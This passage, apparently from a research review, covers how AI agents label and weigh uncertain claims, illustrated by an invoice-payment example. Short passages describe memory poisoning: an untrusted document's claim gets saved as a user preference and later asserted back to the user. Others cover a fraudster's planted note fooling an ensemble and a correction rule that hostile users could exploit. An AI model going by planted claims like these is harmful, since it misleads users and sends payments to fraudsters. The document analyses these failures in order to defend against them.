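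Four values are enough for a computer that receives reports directly from its sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* explains that if computers pass labels to one another, one of them may receive any combination of the four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 values. In a workflow with several agents, passing on the original reports along with the label is probably simpler. Belnap's values also don't distinguish a claim that somebody checked from one that nobody checked, since both count as "told true".

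*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records its reasons for each belief. The program can therefore identify the assumptions behind any belief, and when it drops an assumption, it updates the beliefs that depended on it. Suppose an agent verified the new account by phoning the contact on file, assuming that this person still worked for the supplier. If the agent learns that the contact left months ago, it withdraws the verification and the scheduled payment that relied on it, and leaves everything else in place.

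Doyle later cautioned that the system does not keep beliefs consistent in any important sense. It only ensures that the beliefs it holds are acceptable given the reasons on record. An agent with a recorded reason for each of two conflicting accounts could keep accepting both until someone recorded the conflict.

### Labels that institutions already use

US intelligence agencies formalized their standards for expressing uncertainty after the failure of their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive, ICD 203, put that requirement into practice.

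*Analytic Standards* (2015), the current standards from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to distinguish the information they received from their assumptions, defined as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and from their judgments, the conclusions they draw. If an argument hinges on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change their judgment. So labelling such a claim "assumed" obliges the analyst to consider the consequences of error, which giving it a probability of 0.96 does not.

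The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. "Likely" means 55–80% and "almost certainly" means 95–99%, while confidence depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. For state (c), an analyst could write that the account is almost certainly genuine, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody has checked the email. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, also has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Its confidence scale reflects the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree, so the panel can describe the evidence even when it has no good basis for a probability.

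Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, argue that a clinical AI system should distinguish between unknown, negative, not measured, not documented and unavailable. Their example is a patient's allergies. The record may show that nobody asked, that the patient reported none, that a test was negative, or that another hospital has a list that this system cannot open. The next step is to ask the patient in the first case and to get the list in the last. A system that summarizes all four as "no known allergies" hides the difference, and a doctor may take the phrase as reassurance. Pissarra and Souza want a program to be able to refuse an action that requires a negative test if nobody has done the test.

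In the invoice example, "no fraud reports about this supplier" could similarly mean that a search found none, that nobody searched, or that the fraud database was offline. A builder who uses the label "unknown" should therefore also store why the answer is missing.

Pissarra and Souza also record a claim's origin separately from its standing. The origin might be an observation, a report or an inference, and the standing might be supported, contradicted or superseded. An inference from a report can be no stronger than the report, however many times the system copies it. Their paper is a design argument and contains no test of whether such records improve care.

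### How agent designs use labels

An agent has to apply its labels whenever it receives a new claim. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, divide memory into accepted facts, pending claims and a history of outdated or rejected ones. Suppose the agent has the old account on file when the notice arrives. It can choose among five actions:

- **Append:** accept the new account and leave the old record as it is.
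- **Revise:** accept the new account and move the old one to the history.
- **Ignore:** discard the notice.
- **Reject:** keep the old account and store the new one in the history as rejected.
- **Defer:** keep the old account and store the new one as pending.

The agent would give the same answer after any of the last three actions if someone asked for the supplier's account. But if the supplier phones a week later to ask about the change, only an agent that deferred has a record of the claim waiting to be checked. A training method that grades only the agent's answers cannot teach it this difference. Xiao and colleagues therefore have the system try all five actions from the same starting memory and compare each resulting memory with the correct one.

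Agents can also mistake repetition for support. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted document claiming that the user prefers to make data public. The agent saves a summary of this claim in the user's profile, and in a later session it tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." To prevent this, He and Yu store claims in a graph that links each one to its sources and gives it a role, such as observed event, attributed report or hypothesis. The agent may turn a guess from its model into a hypothesis, but it may never promote anything that depends on a guess or an unverified document to an observed event or an attributed report.

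The same graph shows whether two records support each other. If R(u) is the set of accepted original sources behind record u, then u and v are independent only if R(u) and R(v) are both non-empty and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅. Suppose that in state (c) the new account appears in the email, in the upstream agent's summary and in a ledger entry based on that summary. All three records lead back to the email, so they count as one source. The portal in state (d) is a separate source, but the graph wouldn't show it if one fraudster had both sent the email and broken into the portal.

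Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, combines origin with confidence to limit how strongly an agent may state a claim:

| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's training | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Plain statement |
| A retrieved document | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Plain statement |
| An inference | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Mild hedge |
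| Something the user said | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Mild hedge |

At 0.96, the agent would state a retrieved claim plainly but hedge an inferred one. This gives a claim's origin an effect of its own, but it also makes the agent sound less sure than it is about well-supported inferences, as Cochinescu acknowledges. The ranking of sources is also debatable. Users usually know their own address better than a language model does, yet the agent may state plainly only what it remembers from training.

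Cochinescu's rule for corrections would be dangerous in a payment system. The agent accepts a user's correction if its confidence in the stored claim is below 0.75 or if a retrieved document supports the correction. If it has no stored claim, it accepts whatever the user says. An agent with 0.70 confidence in a stored account would therefore replace it with any account a user gave, even if its own documents contradicted the change. Cochinescu notes that a hostile user could exploit this.

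Labels can also control an agent's actions directly. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) labels each premise of a decision as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence meets a standard that the human expert has set. The agent may take a consequential action only if every premise the action depends on is committed, or if the expert overrides the rule and the system logs the risk.

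Their system also matches the repair to the type of premise that failed. If people disagree about a goal, such as whether a late payment counts as harm, they revise the goals. If an expectation fails, such as that this supplier's notices are reliable, the agent investigates. If the problem is a rule, such as one that sets which check is good enough, the people involved negotiate it. Two disputed premises with the same probability can therefore be referred to different people.

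In *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) rate a decision by its weakest supporting evidence. In their example, a team chooses a database based on a speed test scored at 0.95, a traffic forecast at 0.70 and the supplier's documentation at 0.90. The decision scores 0.70, because the average of 0.85 would hide the weak forecast that the team needs to improve. They also cap scores at 0.35 for untested ideas and at 0.75 for ideas that have passed only a logic check. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date, after which its score becomes 0.1.

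The minimum can be too high, although Gilda and Gilda call it conservative. If we read the scores as probabilities, and the decision is sound only when all three supports hold, the chance that it is sound is at least 0.55 and at most 0.70, which is the minimum score. If the supports are independent, the chance is about 0.60.

They accept that the minimum can also be too low when separate pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose an agent starts at even odds of fraud and runs two independent checks that are each right nine times in ten. Two clean results raise the probability that there is no fraud to about 0.99, but the minimum stays at 0.9. The rule is useful for finding the premise to check next, but much less useful for estimating whether the decision is right.

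### A sample permission table

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an agent's authority should narrow as its evidence gets thinner. People who answer for the agent should set the limits in advance, so that the agent does not set its own while it works. For example, a security agent might be free to contain a threat temporarily but need an operator's confirmation before making a lasting change to policy. A company could apply the same idea to the five labels:

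| Label | Look something up or ask | Take a step it can undo | Take a commit action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed within the agent's authority |
| Assumed | Allowed | Allowed, with the assumption on record | Only if a named person accepts the assumption |
| Unverified | Allowed | Allowed, with a deadline for the check | Only after an independent check |
| Disputed | Allowed | Only if harmless whichever source is right | Escalate, with both records attached |
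| Unknown | Allowed | Only if the step does not need the missing fact | Ask for the fact first |

If an action depends on several claims, the agent follows the strictest row that applies. It does the same when one claim fits two labels, such as an assumption that a new document contradicts.

In state (c), the agent may schedule the payment for Friday if it can still cancel it, and may contact the supplier before then. In state (d), it may set the money aside but not choose an account. The scheduled payment becomes a commit action when the bank sends the money, so the agent must check the label again just beforehand. Otherwise, an unverified payment could go out because nobody cancelled it.

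### When a label adds something to a probability

Some labels are only coarse probabilities. The intelligence scale's "very likely" covers 80% to 95%. In the earlier example of the fallible finance manager, the threshold for paying was 93%, so an agent with only the label "very likely" could not tell whether to pay.

The same is true of labels that a builder derives from payoffs. *Decision rules for imprecise Lockeans* (Kalpak, 2022) examines a theory in which the probability of a claim determines whether a person should believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. The payoffs for true and false beliefs set the thresholds, just as the costs of paying and referring set the threshold of 0.95 for the invoice. Anyone who has the probability and the payoffs can work out these labels, so there is no reason to store them. Kalpak also shows that when the probability is an interval with the threshold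 inside it, the theory does not settle which label applies.

"Unverified" and "disputed" don't correspond to ranges of probability. Suppose the agent gives the new account a probability of 0.96 in both state (c) and state (d). In (c), three percentage points of the 4% doubt come from possible copying errors by the upstream agent, and one from possible forgery. In (d), the agent read the notice itself, so there was no copying. Three points come from the possibility that the portal is up to date, and one from possible forgery. Each check costs 0.5 and reveals only the problem it is designed to find. If the agent finds a problem, it refers the invoice at a cost of 5.

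| | Pay now | Compare with the original email first | Check the portal's date first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State (c), unverified | 4 | 1.65 | 4.5 |
| State (d), disputed | 4 | 4.5 | 1.65 |

The better check reduces the expected cost to 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.65. The other check costs 0.5 and changes nothing. An agent could tell which check to run if it stored the label and the claim's origin, but not if it stored only 0.96.

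The table consists of probabilities, so, as Pearl's approach implies, an agent that had the probability of every result of every check wouldn't need the labels. A label is a short summary of that larger model, which the agent usually doesn't have. Few companies could say whether copying errors account for two points of the doubt or three, but most could say whether anyone had compared the copy with the email. Because the label leaves out how much each possible error adds to the doubt, the agent can tell from it which check to consider, but not whether that check is worth its fee.

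### The costs of relying on labels

The boundaries between labels are vague. Gilda and Gilda consider this the strongest objection to their own levels, because a test can pass without covering the conditions that matter in practice. They reply that the top level means only that someone ran a test and it passed. That is reasonable, but then the agent needs to store the test as well as the label. One employee might mark the new account as verified after phoning the contact on file, and another after phoning the number in the email. The labels would be identical, although the second call gave very little evidence.

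A language model that assigns its own labels may also get them wrong. Even after training on this task, Xiao and colleagues' system left its memory exactly right in only 66% of test cases. Cochinescu avoids part of the problem by having software log a claim's origin from the route by which it arrived, without asking a model to judge it. Software can record expiry dates in the same way. But finding a dispute often requires interpretation, such as recognizing that two company names refer to the same supplier.

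Dykstra warns that an agent that takes an action, tests it and certifies the result is only vouching for itself, and recommends an independent evaluator. A second model with the same prompts, tools and data is not independent, since it is likely to make the same mistakes. Gilda and Gilda go further and currently require a person to finalize each decision. This is safer, but if the agent handles thousands of claims a day, the person will probably approve most of them without checking them.

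A permission table can also give the wrong answer because it leaves out the cost of a mistake. In state (a), the claim is unverified because nobody has checked this particular notice, despite the long record of genuine ones. The table therefore forbids payment even if a wrong payment would cost only 2. Paying would then cost 0.08 on average, while a referral would cost 5. The opposite error, allowing a payment that should be referred, is more dangerous. If one verified account in 200 is wrong and a wrong payment costs 10,000, paying has an expected cost of 50, ten times that of a referral. The table still allows it unless the company has separately limited the agent's authority.

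Gilda and Gilda suggest skipping their system for trivial decisions that are easy to reverse. A company could similarly let the agent pay small unverified invoices and require a manager's approval for large invoices, even when the account is verified. To decide what counts as small or large, the company would need to count how often claims with each label turn out to be wrong.

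## Do sets of probabilities lead to better decisions?

Critics say that an agent with a set of probabilities will choose badly, because it may turn down a guaranteed gain or even pay to avoid free information. In simulated betting on coins, players with sets also earned less than a player with one probability. Results for language models are more favourable to sets, but most come from question answering, where nobody acts on the answer.

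### Two bets that guarantee a gain

The philosopher Adam Elga made the best-known objection in 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which someone offers an agent two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

If p is the probability of heads, bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. An agent with a single probability accepts A when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one of them. A maxmin agent with the interval from 0 to 1 judges each bet by its worst case, a loss of 10, so it refuses A, then B, and ends up with 0. Accepting both would have given it 5 for certain. The same happens with any interval that runs from below 0.4 to above 0.6.

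One reply is that the agent should plan ahead. If it knows that both bets are coming, it can compare whole plans, and accepting both beats refusing both however the coin lands. Even interval dominance, the most permissive of the rules described earlier, then rules out refusing both. The agent also has a reason to follow through after accepting A, because accepting B then replaces a possible loss of 10 with a certain gain of 5.

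Planning doesn't help if B comes as a surprise, but the agent can still make its later choice depend on its earlier one. Refusing A was the better choice only if p is above 0.6, and B is worth taking at all those values, so an agent that refused A should accept B. Oddly, another agent with the same evidence may refuse B if it was never offered A.

Elga argued that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid an agent from refusing both bets. Jake Chandler, as well as Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that a rule may reasonably let an agent refuse both, and that the stricter rule gives counterintuitive answers to other problems.

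Planning ahead and looking back both require the agent to know about both bets. If two copies of an agent each receive one bet, neither copy can use these strategies. Copies that share a single probability will still accept at least one of the bets between them. This advantage of a single probability matters only when separate decisions depend on the same unknown in opposite directions, as with one contract that pays off if a price rises and another that pays off if it falls.

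### A free answer that seems to do harm

Another objection is that new evidence can widen a set of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White illustrated this in 2010 with a painted coin, and the same thing can happen with the invoice.

In state (a), the agent's probability is 0.96, so it pays at an expected cost of 4. Suppose an employee has also examined the notice and either put a tick beside it or left it blank. The employee is never wrong, but the agent doesn't know whether a tick means "genuine" or "suspicious". Let t be the probability that it means "genuine", and let the agent's set include every t from 0.1 to 0.9. If the agent sees a tick, Bayes' rule gives

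P(genuine | tick) = 0.96t / (0.96t + 0.04(1 − t)).

This is about 0.73 when t is 0.1 and 0.995 when t is 0.9. A blank gives the same range with the ends swapped. Whatever the agent sees, its single value of 0.96 widens to the interval from 0.73 to 0.995, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Once a maxmin agent has seen the employee's mark, paying the invoice could cost 27, so it refers the invoice at a cost of 5. If it hadn't seen the mark, it would have paid the invoice at an expected cost of 4. An agent that foresees this would accept an extra cost of up to 1 to avoid seeing the mark.

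An agent with a single probability never has this problem. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot raise the expected cost of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and minimizes that cost. Let L(a | e) be the expected cost of act a after answer e. For a fixed act, as noted earlier, these costs average out to L(a), the cost before the answer. The agent can do at least as well by choosing the cheapest act after each answer:

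Σ P(e) minₐ L(a | e) ≤ minₐ L(a).

If t is 0.9, for example, the agent pays when it sees a tick and refers when it sees a blank. This lowers the expected cost from 4 to 1.06. If t is 0.5, the mark carries no information and the expected cost stays at 4.

Defenders of sets reply that the wider interval is reasonable, because people who disagree about what a tick means can all start at 0.96 and disagree after seeing one without anyone making a mistake. White objected that if an agent knows it will end up with the wide interval whatever it sees, it should already have that interval. But the sets after a tick and after a blank are different, even though their intervals match. After a tick, the high probabilities come from the distributions in which a tick probably means "genuine", and after a blank they come from the others. Unlike an agent that keeps only the interval, one that keeps the whole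 set can therefore work out that asking "What does a tick mean?" would settle the matter and cut the expected cost to 0.2.

Planning ahead helps here too. Before the agent looks at the mark, the plan "pay whatever the mark is" costs 4 for every value of t, while "pay only on a tick" could cost 7.94. A maxmin agent that picks the first plan and keeps to it, as an infra-Bayesian agent would, loses nothing by looking. But after looking, it pays even though paying could cost 27 according to its current set of probabilities.

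Dilation does this harm only when an answer could be evidence for either conclusion. Suppose the agent knows what the answers mean and asks a person who is right between 60% and 95% of the time. If it pays on a yes and refers on a no, the expected cost is between 0.63 and 3.64, so the answer is worth having even for a maxmin agent.

### Betting on coins of unknown bias

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis) describes simulations that compare the two approaches over many bets. In each game, a player watches four tosses of a coin and may then bet on the fifth. The computer draws a price δ at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining earns 0. Each test lasts 1,000 games, and players remember all the earlier tosses. The chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9,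 depending on the test.

The player with a single probability, whom the team named Stan, starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Stan's probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), and Stan bets on heads whenever the price is below that. The other players start with a set of opinions ranging from a strong expectation of heads to a strong expectation of tails. The team paired this set with nine decision rules.

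When the coins were strongly biased, Stan earned more on average than every player that used a set. With the other coins, some of those players matched Stan but none did better. Stan was also the least likely to be losing money overall, even though people often defend sets as the cautious choice. The players that abstained missed early winnings that would have covered their later losses.

*The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), the full study, describes a trade-off. An agent that uses a more varied set of probabilities represents its ignorance better, but it learns more slowly and earns less. Radzvilas and colleagues don't think this is a reason to abandon sets, but they suggest that builders who mainly want successful decisions might do without them.

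*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether a different way of updating would help. Dempster–Shafer theory can assign weight to "heads or tails" without dividing it between the two. From the same starting point, its bounds are always at least as narrow as those of ordinary updating. The table gives the average number of each choice per 1,000 games when the chance of heads was 0.1. A player who knew that chance would bet on heads about 100 times.

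| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stan | 103 | 897 | 0 |
| Set, maxmin | 94 | 829 | 77 |
| Set, minimax regret | 120 | 855 | 25 |
| Set, using the probability closest to one half | 167 | 833 | 0 |
| Dempster–Shafer, maxmin | 95 | 829 | 76 |

With the new theory, the maxmin player abstained about one time fewer per 1,000 games, and Stan still did better. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) examined two more methods in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*. Alpha Cut drops members of the set that gave a very low probability to what happened, and Calibration ties beliefs to observed frequencies. The researchers found Calibration more promising than Alpha Cut, but no player in the series has outperformed Stan.

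The size of Stan's advantage depends on how much evidence it takes to shift the other players' starting opinions. Because the price is random, a maxmin player abstains with a probability equal to the width of its interval. The 77 abstentions fit starting opinions that carry about as much weight as 100 earlier tosses. A player with such opinions abstains from its first game more than 90% of the time, and its interval is still about 0.5 wide after 100 tosses. If the coin lands heads 10% of the time, this player misses about three-quarters of the available winnings in the first five games, but only about 2% over all 1,000.

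A set can start almost as wide and narrow much faster. If its opinions carry the weight of only two tosses, the interval's width after n tosses is 2/(n + 2), which is a third after four, and a maxmin player abstains about three times in 1,000 games. Radzvilas and colleagues accept that a player with a less varied set would earn more, but say that the set would represent the ambiguity less well. That is true of the set as a whole, since it leaves out the opinions that change slowly. But both sets give nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 before the first toss, so most of the lost earnings seem to come from those slow-changing opinions.

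The players also judge each bet separately, which caused the trouble with Elga's bets and the employee's tick. Suppose instead that a player treats every bias as possible and chooses a plan for the first game before seeing any tosses. For each bias, the player works out how far a plan would fall short, on average, of the bets of someone who knows the bias. It then chooses the plan whose largest average shortfall is smallest. That plan is exactly Stan's, with an average shortfall of 1/36 whatever the bias, so this cautious player makes the same bets as Stan without putting weights on the biases.

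These simulations are good evidence about repeated decisions with stable odds and quick feedback. The players knew that the bias never changed, and nobody set the prices to exploit them. But an agent that pays invoices faces fraudsters who change their methods, and it may not learn for weeks that a payment went to the wrong recipient.

### Language models that answer only when one option dominates

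Manchingal and colleagues study a simpler decision, whether a language model should answer a question. The model answers only if interval dominance, applied to five differently trained versions of it, eliminates all options but one. Otherwise, it returns a shortlist of the remaining options.

Suppose two questions each have options A, B and C, and the five versions give these probabilities:

| Option | Average on both questions | Range on question 1 | Range on question 2 |
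| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.22 to 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.62 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |

On question 1, A's lower probability of 0.58 is above B's upper probability of 0.32, so the model answers A. On question 2, the largest lower probability is 0.22. C's upper probability of 0.16 is below this but B's is not, so the model returns A and B. A model that averaged the five versions would treat the two questions the same way.

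On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions. The paper's summary puts their accuracy on those at 89% to 98%, and its detailed results range from 90.5% to 98.4%. To find out how much the credal rule itself contributes, Manchingal and colleagues also averaged the same five versions and let the average answer the same share of questions, starting with those on which it was most certain:

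| Questions and model | Share answered | Accuracy, credal rule | Accuracy, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA, Llama | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The credal rule was at most 1.7 percentage points better than a single averaged probability, and once slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having five versions, and averaging keeps nearly all of it. The credal rule also determines how many questions to answer, while the average needs a threshold for that.

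The credal rule sensibly leads models to commit to fewer answers when the evidence is bad. When the team corrupted the supporting fact that came with each OpenBookQA question, the share of questions on which the models committed fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. Their accuracy on the questions they answered stayed at 89% or more, presumably because they could answer many of them without the fact. On CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage in their own words, replacing the passage cut commitment from 31–48% to 4–8%. Using an average with a threshold fitted to the original questions, Llama and Gemma answered more of the same corrupted questions than they did under the credal rule, but Qwen did not.

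The five versions can also disagree about something as trivial as capitalization. For one question about what families make for Diwali, their probabilities for the first word "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, because some of them gave more probability to "Special". When the program grouped answers by meaning, the lower probability of the shared answer was 0.78 and the model committed to it. Even with grouping, the models committed to an answer on only 1% to 6% of TriviaQA questions with a passage, although their best answers were right 76% to 86% of the time.

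The rule has no threshold to set, but it implies a particular penalty for error. With only two possible answers, one dominates as soon as its lower probability is above one half. In state (b), the lower probability of "genuine" is 0.80, so the model would give that answer, even though a maxmin agent would refer the invoice. On the free-text questions, the rule agreed at least 98.4% of the time with a rule that penalises a wrong answer exactly as much as it rewards a right one. When the team made the penalty four times the reward, Llama answered 16% of CoQA questions instead of 40%, and all of its answers were right. For the invoice, the penalty is 19 times the reward, so an agent that pays whenever the model answers "genuine" would take far too much risk.

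All five versions read the same input, so if a fraudster inserts a false note saying that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone, all five may treat it as true, and the model will then commit with high confidence. The CoQA results give some idea of the danger. When a model committed after the team had replaced the passage, it was right only 22% to 33% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% normally, though each model did this on just 9 to 19 of 250 questions.

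Unfamiliar questions cause a milder form of the problem. The versions had not trained on ARC-Challenge, and on the questions where Qwen was most confident, its intervals averaged 0.96 to 1.00 but it answered 94% correctly. An agent that trusted such a lower bound would pay the invoice when it should refer it.

### Asking a model for a range

Training five versions requires access to a model's weights, which most companies don't have for the strongest models. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model for the lowest plausible and highest defensible probability of each possible answer. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the program prompts the model again. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, the same calculation that gave 0.19 for state (b).

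To test whether this score measures missing knowledge, they had GPT-5-mini learn a letter-scrambling rule from examples. Some letters in the examples were randomly in lower case, so several outputs were equally acceptable and no number of examples could narrow them to one. As they increased this randomness, the model's ordinary stated doubt rose, while the range-based score hardly changed. As they added examples, the model made fewer errors and the range-based score fell, but the stated doubt stayed high. So at least on this artificial task, the range-based score distinguished missing knowledge from randomness that more examples couldn't resolve.

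The team measured how well each score picked out wrong answers on real questions. In the table, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two rows use only questions with a single correct answer.

| Questions | GPT-5, ordinary confidence | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
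| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

The range clearly helped Gemini and made little difference to GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The scores only rank answers, so we can't use them to judge whether a stated lower bound of 0.95 is accurate enough to justify a payment.

Yang and colleagues also found that a model usually chose the answer to which it gave the highest lower probability, as maxmin recommends. This is weak evidence that models reason cautiously, because that answer will often have the highest ordinary probability too.

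### Do models avoid unknown odds because of the evidence?

Choices like Ellsberg's are a more direct test. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, with the payoffs matched. They report "near-complete ambiguity aversion" in models that reason before answering. Their detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which almost always chose the option with the higher expected value when all the odds were known.

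An agent that avoids unknown odds might keep a supplier that delivers late half the time rather than try one with no record. This could be reasonable caution if the aversion reflects missing evidence. But a choice between a known 50% chance and an unknown mix can't measure how strong the aversion is. A model that gives the unknown mix a probability of one half has no reason to prefer either bet, so even a slight habit of choosing the familiar option could make it do so nearly every time. A better test would lower the known chance to 45% or 40%, for example, and find the point at which the model switches to the unknown mix.

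Habit seems to play a part. Tak and colleagues changed the model's emotional state without changing the evidence. A prompt that made it act sad slightly increased its ambiguity aversion, while adding a "sadness" signal to its internal activations reduced the aversion, especially at high stakes. If the model's preferences depended only on the evidence, they would not have changed. Models' training data probably also includes many accounts of Ellsberg's urn in which people choose the known odds.

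Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting a model watch draws from the unknown mix. If a lack of evidence causes its aversion, the aversion should fade as it sees more draws. They could also show the model each bet on its own, since Fox and Tversky found that people's aversion seemed to disappear when they couldn't compare the bets.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on similar urns to estimate how closely their choices follow expected utility. The estimate is a number α. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αη), where η is that option's expected utility, so a model with α = 0 chooses at random. Helzner says the method is unsuitable for testing ambiguity aversion because it assumes a single probability for each event. An agent that consistently avoided unknown odds could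 appear to choose erratically under this method.

### When someone takes over the declined cases

In the coin games, players that abstained earned nothing because nobody took over the bet, whereas an agent that defers usually passes the decision to someone who may know more. Even so, an expert would have helped Stan little in these games. In the first game, a person who knew the bias would earn on average only 1/36 more than Stan, out of available winnings of between 0.25 and 0.41. Stan should therefore pay no more than about 0.03 for help, and less in later games. Deferral is worth more when the agent learns slowly and the other person already knows the answer, such as a supplier who is asked about its own bank account.

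The shortlists from Manchingal and colleagues could also make deferral less work for a person, who could choose between two answers instead of starting from nothing. On the multiple-choice questions, the returned sets, including those with a single answer, contained the correct option 89% to 98% of the time. After the team replaced the CoQA passages, the sets contained it only 24% to 28% of the time. A person given one of those lists might pick the most plausible wrong answer without realizing that the right one was missing. The team did not test this with people.

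None of these studies both penalized an agent for handing over a decision and counted the helper's mistakes along with the agent's own. So we don't know whether an agent would do better applying a cost threshold to its lower probability than to a calibrated average. A fair comparison would give both methods the same model, the same penalty for handing over and the same fallible helper. It should also include cases that none of the model's versions has trained on, because the two methods are most likely to differ there.

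## Do labels stay accurate as claims are stored and passed on?

A permission table works only if a claim's label is right when the agent assigns it and still attached when the agent acts. Suppose an agent labels 90% of claims correctly, and each of five later handoffs between programs preserves a correct label 95% of the time. If nobody corrects errors along the way, only about 70% of claims have the right label when the agent acts (0.9 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.70). If every handoff preserved correct labels, this would rise to 90%, since the labels that were wrong at the start would stay wrong.

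### Getting the label right at the start

A starting accuracy of 90% may be too optimistic. A quarter of the records that Xiao and colleagues' trained memory system stored as fact should not have been accepted. Five rival systems did worse, at 28% to 34%. All of them became less accurate over 200 successive updates, because each update built on the errors of earlier ones.

A builder who checks only an agent's answers could easily miss errors in its memory. Mem0, one of the rivals, left its memory exactly right in only 55% of cases, compared with 66% for the trained system. But their scores for answering questions from memory were nearly the same, at 78.4 out of 100 for Mem0 and 78.8 for the trained system.

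Even when software logs a claim's origin, as in Cochinescu's design, the agent still has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Cochinescu tested the combination on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, in 120 scripted conversations about the capitals and continents of 60 countries. Half of the simulated user's statements and corrections were false. Cochinescu set pass marks before the test, and the system missed three of them:

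| What the system should do | Pass mark | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match its wording to its accuracy better than an agent that always asserts or always hedges | Calibration error lower by at least 0.02 | Error of 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.035 or less for always asserting |
| Contradict itself less often than an agent with no stored beliefs | Rate lower by at least 0.03 | Lower by 0.029 |
| Make fewer confident false statements than a version that ignores origins | Rate lower by at least 0.02 | Lower by 0.012 |

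The first failure comes mostly from the calibration measure, which counted every plain statement as a claim of 90% confidence. About 90% of the answers were right, so an agent that stated every answer plainly looked almost perfectly calibrated. But the system was also too cautious. Its mildly hedged answers were right 96.8% of the time, and it hedged most of them only because its rules forbid stating inferences plainly.

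The third failure matters more for status labels. The full system cut confident false statements from 8.7% to 1.8%, but the version that ignored origins also cut them to about 3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the confidence estimates and from declining to answer, which reduced the share of questions answered from 92.5% to 83.3%.

Cochinescu then measured the chance that a right answer gets stronger wording than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The system scored 0.66 when it estimated confidence by asking the model the same question eight more times and counting how often the answers agreed. It scored 0.41 when it instead used the average probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. The small model could give wrong answers a high token probability, such as 0.94 for a country's former capital. The system stated such errors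 plainly, while its origin rules made it hedge accurate inferences. Without those rules, the same token probabilities scored 0.57, so the poor result came from combining the two.

Both scores are uncertain because all 120 conversations reuse the same 60 facts. When Cochinescu accounted for this, the 95% intervals were 0.45 to 0.89 for agreement and 0.30 to 0.57 for token probability, and both include 0.5. Results from a model this small are also a poor guide to how current models would perform.

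### Checking claims against tool receipts

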